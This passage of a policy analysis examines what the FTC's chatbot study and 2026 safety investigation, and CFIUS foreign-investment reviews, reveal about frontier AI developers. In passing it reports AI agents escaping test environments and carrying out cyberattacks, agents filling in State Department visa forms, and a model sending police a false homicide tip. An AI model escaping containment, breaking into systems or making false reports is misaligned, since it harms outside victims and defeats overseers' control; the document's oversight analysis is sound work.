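The companies probably did not read it that way. The FTC's introduction to the order describes a study of AI companions, with particular attention to age limits, advertising and the handling of user data. The order encourages companies to discuss narrower searches with staff. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably have proposed leaving out tests unrelated to companionship or children, and consumer protection staff would have had little reason to refuse.

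Still, the FTC has already written most of an order that could collect such results. The agency would have to replace "AI companion" with a definition of a frontier model and say explicitly that harms include cyberattacks and weapons. The requests for test methods, release thresholds and rejected safeguards could stay almost as they are. The agency would also need a suitable purpose for the study, but "safety" is one of three subjects in the title of the resolution authorizing the chatbot study.

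### What has come out of the chatbot study

As far as the public can tell, the FTC's chatbot study has not found much yet. The companies' answers were due in late October 2025, unless staff gave them longer. Eight months later the report was "forthcoming", according to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. It was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026.

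Ferguson hoped that the findings would help lawmakers decide how strictly to regulate companion chatbots. But by June 2026, at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026), the news service that interviewed Ferguson.

The study could also lead to enforcement. Ferguson told MLex that it would inform the FTC's strategy for dealing with chatbots. When the study began, Commissioner Mark Meador said in a statement published by the FTC that the agency should not hesitate to act if later, targeted inquiries showed violations. The FTC would normally use civil investigative demands for those inquiries. A company's answers to the study might give staff leads for an investigation but would not replace one. The broader safety investigation that the agency opened in 2026 is separate from the study.

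### The questions, sorted by what security officials need

The table covers what the FTC asked, since the chatbot answers remain confidential.

| Kind of visibility | Partnerships order, 2024 | Chatbot order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | No direct question. Management papers on competition might discuss them. | Testing and red-teaming of models behind chatbots, and assessments of harm. No explicit question about hacking or weapons. |
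| Training runs and computing power | Cloud contracts, use of cloud computing and limits on supply. No schedule of training runs. | Training data and methods. Nothing on computing power. |
| Protection of model weights | Nothing on security. Contracts may show that a partner has access to a model. | Nothing. The questions about access concern users' personal information. |
| Incidents | Nothing | Harmful outputs, complaints, users breaking the rules and employees' concerns. No question about theft of weights or models breaking into other systems. |
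| Internal use of unreleased models | Nothing. Documents about product plans might mention unreleased models. | Companion products in development, but not the company's own use of its models. |
| Foreign ownership or access | Terms of the deal with an American partner. Nothing on foreign investors or users. | Every owner of an unlisted company, with the size of each stake. Nothing on foreign users. |

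Neither order covered how companies protect model weights or use unreleased models internally. A contract or planning document could happen to include some relevant facts, but a company that had suffered a serious theft could have answered both orders truthfully without mentioning it.

The chatbot order would bring in an enormous amount of information about incidents, perhaps more than staff could use. It requires records of each message that breaks a company's rules, which could mean millions of messages for a popular chatbot. But almost all of this information concerns conversations. The main requests would not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's network during an internal test, because there would be no chatbot user and no complaint. If an employee had raised a concern about the break-in, the company would have to produce the document only if the concern related to its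 companion products.

The FTC's most useful unexpected request was about ownership. It required any company without listed shares to identify everyone with an ownership interest, which covered OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, all private in September 2025. That would include foreign investors who hold shares directly. The FTC did not ask for owners' nationality or who had invested in a fund that held shares, so a foreign government with money in an American fund might appear only under the fund's name.

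The order barely covers foreign access. It defines a user as a person who is in the United States or whom the company presumes to be there. This suits an agency that protects American consumers, but it excludes the foreign users who would most interest a security agency. None of the usage figures would show whether a restricted model was widely used by engineers at a foreign weapons laboratory.

### How long the answers took

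When the chatbot study began, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the FTC often takes years to collect information under section 6(b), write a report and approve it for release. Two earlier studies show how much the time can vary. One covered acquisitions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and the other the data practices of social media and video streaming companies.

| Study | Orders sent | Report published | Time taken |
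|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions by technology companies | February 2020 | September 2021 | 19 months |
| Social media and video streaming | Late 2020 | September 2024 | Almost four years |
| AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | Just under 12 months |
| Companion chatbots | September 2025 | Apparently none by early December 2026 | Almost 15 months so far |

The partnerships study was quick by these standards, and its small scope must have helped. Staff sent five requests about three deals. The chatbot order has more than four times as many requests and asks seven companies for monthly figures by age group. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC had chosen the firms selectively because "we didn't want this thing to last forever." He feared that the industry would change before the FTC published its report. Among the frontier developers under study, xAI's owner has already listed its shares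 and OpenAI has reorganized.

A narrow question can still produce a valuable answer. In its acquisitions study, the FTC counted 616 deals that merger law had not required the five companies to report, a number anyone could understand without interpreting internal strategy papers. A study that asked developers to list every organization with a copy of their model weights might be similarly quick, and it would be more useful to a security official than hundreds of pages about corporate strategy.

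FTC staff also wait less than the publication date suggests, because they can read documents as soon as they arrive. In the partnerships study, the first deadline was around mid-March 2024, but companies kept providing information until September. Staff therefore waited up to eight months for the full set, and the public waited about four more. Eight months is tolerable for understanding how the industry works, but far too slow for examining a model before release, let alone responding to a theft.

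Even a quick study goes out of date. In November 2024, two months after the companies finished providing information, Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic and become its primary partner for training models. FTC staff could mention the deal in their report because Amazon had announced it publicly.

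## What is the FTC's 2026 safety investigation asking AI developers?

The FTC used its two studies to learn how AI companies do business. Since the summer of 2026 it has been investigating whether companies have broken the law in connection with the safety of their AI models. Its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly cover security incidents, which is the closest the agency has come to asking what a security official would ask. But it has to tie those questions to deception or injury of consumers, which is fairly easy for a chatbot on sale and much harder for a model that a company keeps in-house.

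### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC had made a similar inquiry before, in a 20-page civil investigative demand to OpenAI that the Washington Post published in July 2023. The FTC asked whether the company had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security, or to risks of harm to consumers. It explicitly included harm to reputation, because ChatGPT sometimes invented damaging statements about real people. It also asked about a bug in March 2023 that had let some users see other people's chat titles and payment details.

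On safety, the FTC asked how OpenAI trained its models, how it assessed their risks before release and what it had done about false statements. The public never learned the answers. The FTC does not appear to have sued OpenAI, settled with it or announced that it had closed the investigation. An FTC investigation can end without a public outcome, and officials elsewhere in government would then learn nothing from it unless the FTC chose to share its findings.

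### From a summer inquiry to demands for testimony

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The New York Post had reported the investigation first. Technology executives had signed the voluntary accord at the White House a day earlier (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

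A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry. According to Infobae, the official also named METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyze incidents involving their AI agents. METR doesn't sell chatbots, so the FTC is more likely to want information from it than to suspect it of wrongdoing. That information could be very useful, since an outside investigator's notes may be franker than a company's own summary.

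On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed this but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The description of the FTC's demands came from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios.

The FTC went further on 26 October, when it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). CBS News had earlier suggested that the companies might have to testify before Congress. That looks like a mistake, because witnesses in an FTC investigation answer questions from the agency's own staff, normally in private.

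| What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|
| The FTC opened the investigation in the summer | The FTC |
| The investigation includes METR | A senior FTC official, unnamed, speaking to Reuters |
| Anthropic and OpenAI received demands on 14 October | An FTC spokesperson |
| Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | Axios, whose account came from an unnamed source |
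| Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies, received demands to testify | An FTC spokesperson |
| OpenAI executives received demands to testify | Nobody has confirmed it |

The unnamed source's account of the documents is probably right, because one of the source's predictions has been partly confirmed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the same person predicted the FTC would seek testimony from top executives at both companies. Within two weeks, the FTC had confirmed this for Anthropic.

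It still leaves out how the FTC defines a "security incident", which is what matters most to a security official. A narrow definition would cover leaks of customer data, while a broad one would also cover stolen model weights, or an AI agent that left its test environment and got into somebody else's network. The demands are not public. Parts of them would become public if either company petitioned the commissioners to narrow its demand, but apparently neither had done so by early December. OpenAI told Axios that it would work constructively with the FTC.

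The FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the witnesses to appear when Infobae reported on the demand for testimony, and this apparently had not changed by early December. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work and was nominated as a commissioner by President Trump, had his Senate confirmation hearing on 1 December. He hinted that the agency was looking into how Google builds AI into the search engine that schools use, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report. He declined to discuss nonpublic investigations, so it is unclear whether the Google inquiry is part of the same investigation.

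### How an unsafe model could break consumer law

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but no general rule requiring AI to be safe. Its lawyers would therefore have to show either that a company misled consumers about safety or that its poor safeguards injured consumers or were likely to.

Deception is the simpler theory. Suppose a developer tells customers that its agents cannot leave the workspace they are given, while its own engineers have recorded several escapes. The statement is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and it could easily affect the decision to buy. The FTC would not have to prove that anyone suffered damage. It presumably asked for both marketing materials and incident records so that it could compare what a company promised with what it knew. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise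 it, so a developer that called a model safe without testing it could face a deception claim even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Vague claims, such as a slogan about taking safety seriously, are safer for a company because they are hard to prove false. Frank warnings are also hard to prove false, and Anthropic has given many. In its prospectus, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a reprinted Reuters report. The FTC would have trouble arguing that a company that gives such warnings had hidden the dangers of AI in general, so it would need to point to a specific promise about a specific product.

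A practice can be unfair without a false statement if it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial and unavoidable injury that outweighs any benefits. The FTC has used this theory against companies with weak computer security. Hackers broke into the systems of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment card details. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the FTC could pursue Wyndham's poor security as an unfair practice, even though hackers had committed the thefts.

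When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the victims may never have dealt with the developer. A 2010 appeals court decision helps the FTC in such cases. A company called Neovi ran a website where people could create checks without proving that the bank account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The court held Neovi responsible for the strangers' losses. A developer that lets a capable hacking agent onto the internet without proper controls is in a somewhat similar position. It could reply that realistic testing benefits consumers by making models safer. The FTC would then ask why the company could not have tested the agent in a properly sealed environment.

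If the FTC won, it would also have to say precisely what the company must change. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a "reasonable" data security program without defining "reasonable". An order to keep AI agents "reasonably contained" could fail for the same reason. FTC lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for detailed technical information about safeguards, some of which would also interest a security official.

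### Security questions that fit badly

Both theories require an effect on consumers, but the incidents that most worry security officials often have other victims. According to a New York Times report cited by Infobae, Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the website of the State Department, which is not a consumer. Anthropic also disclosed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. The tip might have harmed an innocent person, but the FTC would have to show that it caused substantial injury or was likely to. That would be easier to show for an attack on a platform that holds many people's data.

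The FTC can still ask about incidents it could not sue over. Under *Morton Salt*, a demand only has to be reasonably relevant to a lawful inquiry, and an agent's behavior on a government website is relevant to whether the developer's safeguards work. So the investigation may well collect more than the FTC could use in court.

The FTC would find it harder to ask about an unreleased model that a company uses only internally, because no consumer has bought it and the company has probably made no advertising claims about it. The FTC could still ask if the model had escaped and harmed outsiders, or if the company had used customers' private data to run it or broken a public promise to test it. Without a connection like these, the developer's lawyers could reasonably object that the question has nothing to do with consumer protection.

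The FTC knows how to investigate the theft of customer data, because customers lose money or privacy. If a foreign intelligence service stole an AI model's weights, customers might not notice. The FTC could argue that criminals would eventually use the model against consumers, but a court might find that injury too remote. The FTC would have a stronger case for deception if the developer had assured business customers that its weights were secure.

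Computing power has even less to do with the theory. A developer does not usually tell consumers how large its next training run will be, and the size of the run does not injure them. Foreign access would be relevant if, for example, a company had promised to keep users' data in the United States, but investigating that promise would not reveal which foreign engineers are using a restricted model.

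### Is the FTC singling out Anthropic?

Anthropic said in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also said the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm the company's warning.

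Anthropic has some reason to think the government is singling it out. According to its prospectus, the president told federal agencies in February to stop using its models, and the Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk to national security. In June, the government imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models. The timing of the FTC's demands for testimony also looks bad. The agency sent them on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed this to a reporter, although the agency usually keeps its investigations private.

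However, the prospectus is weak evidence of the FTC's motives. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include anything that might go wrong. A warning about unfair treatment shows that Anthropic considers it possible. The investigation does not seem to have deterred investors, since the shares jumped on the first day of trading.

The FTC explains the investigation as a response to consumer harm. Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the damage their chatbots do. He said that reviews of system logs showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, which would make it harder for a developer to blame the model for acting on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported agents that escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks, which gave a consumer protection agency good reason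 to investigate.

The best evidence against retaliation is that OpenAI received a demand on the same day as Anthropic, apparently on the same subjects. Eight states also sued OpenAI that day over ChatGPT's safety, particularly for minors, so state officials were worried about harm to consumers too. The FTC probably had a good enough reason to investigate both companies. It is more difficult to judge whether the FTC has pressed Anthropic harder since then, because outsiders don't know who else has to testify.

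### What happened when Media Matters sued

A company that suspects retaliation can go to court, as the nonprofit Media Matters did. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that Elon Musk's social network X was placing advertisements next to pro-Nazi content. In May 2025, four months after Ferguson became chairman, the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand for a long list of internal documents, including financial records and journalistic material. The FTC did not explain that it was investigating possible illegal boycotts by advertisers until Media Matters sued, according to Sullum (2026), in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault*, an opinion piece sharply critical of the agency. Before his appointment, Ferguson had promoted his record of "standing up" to "the radical left", and he later hired several critics of Media Matters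 as senior staff.

In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand. She found that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated the investigation, as reported in Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend her order, but the court refused in October. Two of its judges said the FTC had not shown it was likely to win.

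The FTC also argued that Media Matters had sued too early, because a recipient should wait until the agency asks a court to enforce the demand. This timing matters a lot to AI companies because the FTC might never go to court, and they would face an unresolved investigation in the meantime. A brief described in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026) supported Media Matters on this point but not on the retaliation claim. Media Matters then found further support in a Supreme Court ruling for an anti-abortion pregnancy center, according to *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026).

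The appeals court never decided either question. On 4 May 2026 Media Matters announced a settlement in which the FTC promised never to send it the same demand or a similar one (Koenig 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). In *Fight, Don't Fold*, the group's president, Carusone, called this a total victory and a "roadmap" for others. The settlement is a win for Media Matters, but the legal precedent is weaker than "roadmap" suggests. It consists of one judge's preliminary findings and the appeals court's refusal to suspend them.

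NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has also accused the FTC of retaliation. The FTC withdrew its subpoena in that case too, then argued that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeals court was still considering the question of harm when it heard the case in October (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

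Anthropic would have a weaker claim than either. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, it would have to show that the FTC acted because of its speech. Media Matters could point out that the FTC was investigating the effects of its journalism, which the Constitution protects. Anthropic's calls for caution about AI are also protected, but its agents' break-ins are not speech, and they give the FTC an obvious alternative reason to investigate. Anthropic might do better by challenging individual questions. For example, if the FTC asked for its communications with members of Congress about AI legislation, a judge might well suspect retaliation.

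### An FTC that answers to the president

For 90 years the president could fire FTC commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in 2025 anyway. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, was told that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. She sued and won in the lower courts.

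On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues people on behalf of the United States, and the majority considered all of this executive. The Court wrote in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had unsettled more than a century of law and left the lower courts with chaos.

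The president can now fire a commissioner for refusing to investigate a company the president dislikes, or for insisting on investigating one he favors. The Court's ruling could be useful for national security, because a commissioner who refused a White House request to look into an incident at an AI developer would risk being fired. But the ruling changed only who controls the commissioners. The FTC still needs a purpose related to consumers or competition, and the First Amendment still forbids it to punish speech.

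The ruling may also make retaliation claims more plausible, though not necessarily successful. When commissioners depend on the president for their jobs, a company can argue that his hostility toward it explains their actions. Before the ruling, the FTC could have answered that he had no power over them.

The commission also no longer has any members from the minority party. The law allows five commissioners, with no more than three from the same party. Only two were serving in early December, both Republicans, and Mufarrige would be the third. When Ferguson was in the minority, he published his objections to the partnerships report, so readers could see where the commissioners disagreed. No minority commissioner can now do the same for the safety investigation. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a bare majority, before the FTC acts. The Congressional Research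 Service thinks such rules might limit the president's influence but would make it harder for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

### Do the demands punish companies for being open?

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents, and they were the first companies to receive the FTC's demands. A developer that had the same problems but said nothing may have received no demand. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed, and they might advise engineers to write less down, describe an escape as a minor technical fault, or keep outside investigators away from the logs. The inclusion of METR makes this worse, because a company that invites an independent group to examine an incident may be creating evidence for the FTC. This should worry a government that wants to hear about incidents quickly.

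The objection is serious, but it depends on the assumption that the companies came forward promptly and voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed the false homicide tip about three months after it happened. According to Infobae, Ars Technica noted that both companies had been slow to report some incidents. Staying silent is also risky when an incident has outside victims, because they may go public first. If the company has been advertising its safety in the meantime, its silence could strengthen a deception case. The White House task force on which Ferguson serves has also ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so a company that stayed silent would defy the administration.

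An FTC demand is not a penalty, but companies have to pay lawyers, search for documents and prepare executives to testify. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford this, but it might put a smaller developer or a nonprofit evaluator in serious financial trouble. What the FTC does after the investigation will matter more to whether companies report incidents. They will conclude that reporting is a mistake if the FTC sues a company over an incident it reported quickly and fixed, but openness will look safer if the agency pursues false promises and hidden incidents instead.

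The FTC could weaken the objection considerably by sending the same questions to Google, Meta and xAI, whether or not they have reported incidents. Companies would then gain much less by not reporting incidents, and officials could find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic have more accidents or just report more. The FTC has said that more organizations will receive demands, but by early December it had not named them.

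## What does CFIUS learn when foreign money enters an AI company?

CFIUS exists to protect national security, so it can ask an AI developer directly who can copy its model weights. The FTC would have to connect that question to consumers. But CFIUS can ask only when a foreign investor gains control of the developer or some kind of inside access. State-backed funds from the Gulf now own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and neither the companies nor the government appears to have said whether CFIUS reviewed any of those investments.

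### Which investments CFIUS can review

The older part of CFIUS's jurisdiction covers deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses it. The law sets no minimum stake. A foreign investor with 15 percent of the votes and a veto over the choice of chief executive might have control, while one that buys 10 percent or less purely as a passive investment does not.

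The 2018 law added some smaller investments, but only in what the regulations call a "TID U.S. business". The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. The definition, which Floyd (2025) quotes, includes any company that designs, tests or develops a critical technology. It also includes companies that run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, a minority stake in such a company counts if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

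- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to it;
- a say in decisions about critical technology, sensitive data or critical infrastructure, other than by voting shares.

A leading chatbot developer's data alone probably makes it a TID business. The regulations cover, for example, identifiable health information that a company holds on more than a million people, and chatbot users often discuss their health. xAI is an easier case because its owner, SpaceX, makes rockets, which are on the government's list of munitions.

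Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are exempt from the rules on minority stakes. The exemption does not cover investors from Japan or the Gulf states.

### When the parties have to file

Most parties can choose whether to report a deal. Heifetz and Grotto explain in a paper published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini that CFIUS can review many more deals than parties must report. Some parties file voluntarily because clearance normally prevents CFIUS from reopening the deal. Without clearance, CFIUS could start a review years after closing, and the president could order the investor to sell.

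In two situations, eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before the deal closes. One is when an investor at least 49 percent owned by a single foreign government acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business.

The other situation involves critical technology. The parties have to file if the developer would need a license to export its technology to the investor, and the investor is getting control or one of the kinds of access listed above. CFIUS applies the same test to anyone who owns a quarter or more of the investor, so a fund based in a friendly country could trigger the requirement because of its main shareholder. Parties who fail to file risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

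### Are model weights a critical technology?

What CFIUS learns depends on export controls, because it uses other agencies' lists to define critical technologies instead of keeping its own. Those lists cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and sensitive commercial technology. An item on the Commerce Department's export control list counts if the department controls it under an international arrangement, for regional stability, or to prevent secret listening. Emerging technologies controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act also count.

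In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list as entry 4E091, part of a package of controls on AI chips and models. The department controls the chips largely for reasons of regional stability. If it controls the weights for the same reasons, the weights would qualify as a critical technology.

The Trump administration abandoned the package in May 2025, and accounts of its current legal status differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department rescinded the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also calls the entry unenforced. The difference matters to CFIUS because the filing test depends on whether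 an export "would" require a license. If the entry is still on the books, a literal reader could conclude that exporting weights would require one, even though the government would not punish anyone for exporting them without it. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to file, but it would be hard to justify fining a company that didn't, since the filing requirement would rest on a rule the government does not enforce.

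The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, arguably made them critical technologies while it was in force. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department relied partly on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows temporary controls on emerging technology. That provision is part of section 1758, which CFIUS's definition of critical technologies includes. Any foreign investor who signed a deal for an observer seat at Anthropic during that period might have had to report it.

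This is an inference from the two legal texts, and neither agency appears to have confirmed it. The directive's legal basis was also shaky. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model over the internet does not release the technology inside it, so the department may have had no power to restrict such access. But the essay accepts that direct access to weights probably does release technology, and CFIUS would worry most about an investor having that access.

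The department ended the license requirement on 30 June, after only 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The filing rule depends on a technology's status when the parties sign their agreement, so the directive would not have affected a deal signed the day before it took effect.

Weights are therefore an unsettled case at best. The Commerce Department could settle it without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests it could add powerful models to a temporary control category, 0Y521. The department controls items in that category for regional stability, so the models would count as critical technologies. Many foreign investors would then have to report to CFIUS before getting inside access to a developer.

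### A sovereign fund buys 3 percent

Suppose a Gulf sovereign wealth fund wants to buy 3 percent of a private American frontier developer. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic in June. At that valuation, the stake would cost about $29 billion.

If the fund receives only shares and financial reports, CFIUS has no jurisdiction. The fund can vote its shares like any other shareholder. It can read the developer's accounts, because the regulations do not treat financial results as technical information. Officials who see the deal in the news can ask the parties what other rights the fund received, but they cannot start a review if it received none.

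If the fund pays the same price for the same 3 percent but can also send a nonvoting observer to board meetings, the deal becomes a covered investment, provided the developer is a TID business. The eCFR has a very similar example, in which a foreign company buys 4 percent of a manufacturer and gets to observe its board.

A board observer at a frontier developer could hear when the next model will be ready, how it did in safety tests and whether anyone had broken into the company's network. Semafor reports that the chairman of MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. If MGX had an observer on a developer's board, a foreign security official might learn these things before any American one did.

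| | 3 percent, no special rights | 3 percent and a board observer |
|---|---|---|
| Can CFIUS review it? | No | Yes, if the developer is a TID business |
| Must the parties file? | No | Only if the developer has critical technology that it would need a license to export to the fund. The stake is too small for the rule on government-backed investors. |
| What can officials learn? | The terms of the deal, if they ask | The fund's full ownership, the terms of the deal, and the developer's technology and security |
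| Can they impose conditions? | No | Yes, for example by keeping the observer out of technical discussions |

The observer seat does not guarantee that the parties will tell CFIUS about the deal. If model weights are not a critical technology and the developer has no other sensitive exports, the parties can close without filing and take the risk that CFIUS contacts them about it.

The fund could also buy its shares first and ask for the observer seat a year later. The eCFR text covers this, because a change in an existing investor's rights can itself require a filing. But someone has to notice the change, and a revised shareholder agreement doesn't get the press coverage that a $29 billion purchase does.

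### What a filing contains

CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. The regulations require parties filing a notice to submit the deal documents, the investor's chain of ownership, any special rights a foreign government has over the investor, and the investor's plans for the American company. The parties must also submit personal details of the investor's directors, senior officers and larger shareholders, which allows security agencies to run checks on them.

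Covington (2023) reported that CFIUS requires details of every direct and indirect foreign owner, including all of a fund's limited partners, who provide money but do not run the fund. CFIUS expects this even if the fund promised its partners confidentiality. A notice should therefore reveal a foreign government that invested through an American fund, whereas the answers to the FTC's chatbot order might have named only the fund.

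The notice also describes the developer's products, its government contracts and any export-controlled technology. It must include the developer's cybersecurity plan, if it has one. The plan could give officials a first look at how the company protects its weights, which the FTC did not ask about in either of its studies. A standard notice does not include the results of dangerous-capability tests, a schedule of training runs or an account of how the company uses unreleased models.

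Officials can ask about these in follow-up questions. If the fund's engineers were going to work with an unreleased model, for example, CFIUS could reasonably ask what that model can do. The parties normally have three business days to answer, compared with the 45 days the FTC allowed for its studies. CFIUS can reject a notice if they do not respond, so a developer waiting for billions of dollars has a strong incentive to answer. The committee can also issue subpoenas. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help with reviews, so CFIUS can probably understand a technical answer better than the FTC can.

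Meanwhile, the Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat the deal poses. Congress extended the Director's deadline from 20 days to 30 in 2018, according to Counsel Stack's notes on the law. The analysis draws on all the relevant intelligence agencies and concentrates on whether the investor intends to cause harm and is able to, for instance by passing technology to China. Other members of the committee assess how exposed the American company is and what the damage would be. The intelligence analysts might therefore learn a lot about a fund's Chinese business partners, but much less about the developer's models.

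A full review is still too slow for an emergency. CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice and can take another 45 to investigate. In 2025, notices that went to an investigation took 82.8 days on average, according to the National Law Review. That average excludes more than 120 days when three lapses in government funding suspended CFIUS's deadlines. Withdrawing a notice and filing it again can also add months.

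### Mitigation agreements as a continuing source

CFIUS normally stops receiving information once it clears a deal, unless the parties have signed a mitigation agreement. In that case, officials can keep asking questions for years. CFIUS, in its annual report to Congress for 2025, listed the conditions it had imposed that year. Several would suit an AI developer well:

- limits on sharing technical information with the investor;
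- rules that only authorized people may enter certain facilities or use certain systems;
- separate computer networks;
- government approval before data moves to a new location;
- a security officer or board member whom the government has approved;
- approval before foreign nationals visit.

The companies have to file regular reports and tell the government about actual or suspected violations. Officials can demand more information, bring in outside auditors and inspect the premises. During site visits in 2025, they interviewed executives and ordinary employees, reviewed records and systems, and checked who had physical or electronic access to protected material. If they did the same at a frontier developer, they could check directly whether a contractor was able to download the model weights.

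No FTC order has produced anything comparable from an AI company. But CFIUS may address only risks that arise from the foreign investment. It could require a developer to record every attempt by the investor's staff to open a file of model weights. It would have trouble justifying making the developer report every escape by one of its AI agents, because the investor has nothing to do with those escapes.

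The government has also become less willing to sign long agreements. A White House policy of February 2025, quoted by A&O Shearman, called for conditions that a company can complete within a fixed time instead of "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". This makes sense if the risk has a simple fix, such as selling one sensitive subsidiary. It does not suit a frontier developer, which will have a more powerful model to protect every few months, so what an official learns from a single check of its safeguards will soon be out of date.

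### The record for 2025

CFIUS handled slightly more filings in 2025 than in 2024, but officials made far fewer visits to companies under mitigation. The 2024 figures come from the National Law Review.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered transactions reviewed or assessed | 325 | 347 |
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Transactions involving critical technology companies | 150 | 166 |
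| Mitigation agreements and conditions monitored at year's end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |

The National Law Review estimates that the 347 transactions represent about 274 distinct deals. Some deals were counted more than once because the parties withdrew a notice and filed it again, or filed a declaration before CFIUS asked them for a notice. The parties considered 51 of the 140 declarations mandatory.

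CFIUS cleared 92 declarations, or about two-thirds, and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It opened an investigation into 114 of the 207 notices. It cleared only 15 of the notices with mitigation agreements, though it imposed some kind of condition or order in connection with 25. The president prohibited the deal in two cases.

The fall in site visits matters more for security than the small increase in filings. There were 40 visits for 234 agreements and conditions, or about one for every six. The funding lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when many officials could not work normally, may explain some of the decline. But even a complete six-week shutdown would not explain a drop of half. CFIUS does not appear to have fined any company in 2025, according to A&O Shearman.

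CFIUS looks for unreported deals in news stories, commercial databases, tips, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90 of them. It opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Parties in two other cases filed before CFIUS formally asked.

These numbers could mean that CFIUS misses a lot, or that most of the thousands were harmless or outside its jurisdiction. Nobody outside the government can tell which. Deals with frontier developers are usually easy to find, because large funding rounds are widely reported. Officials still need to learn which rights the investor received, and they can ask through an inquiry.

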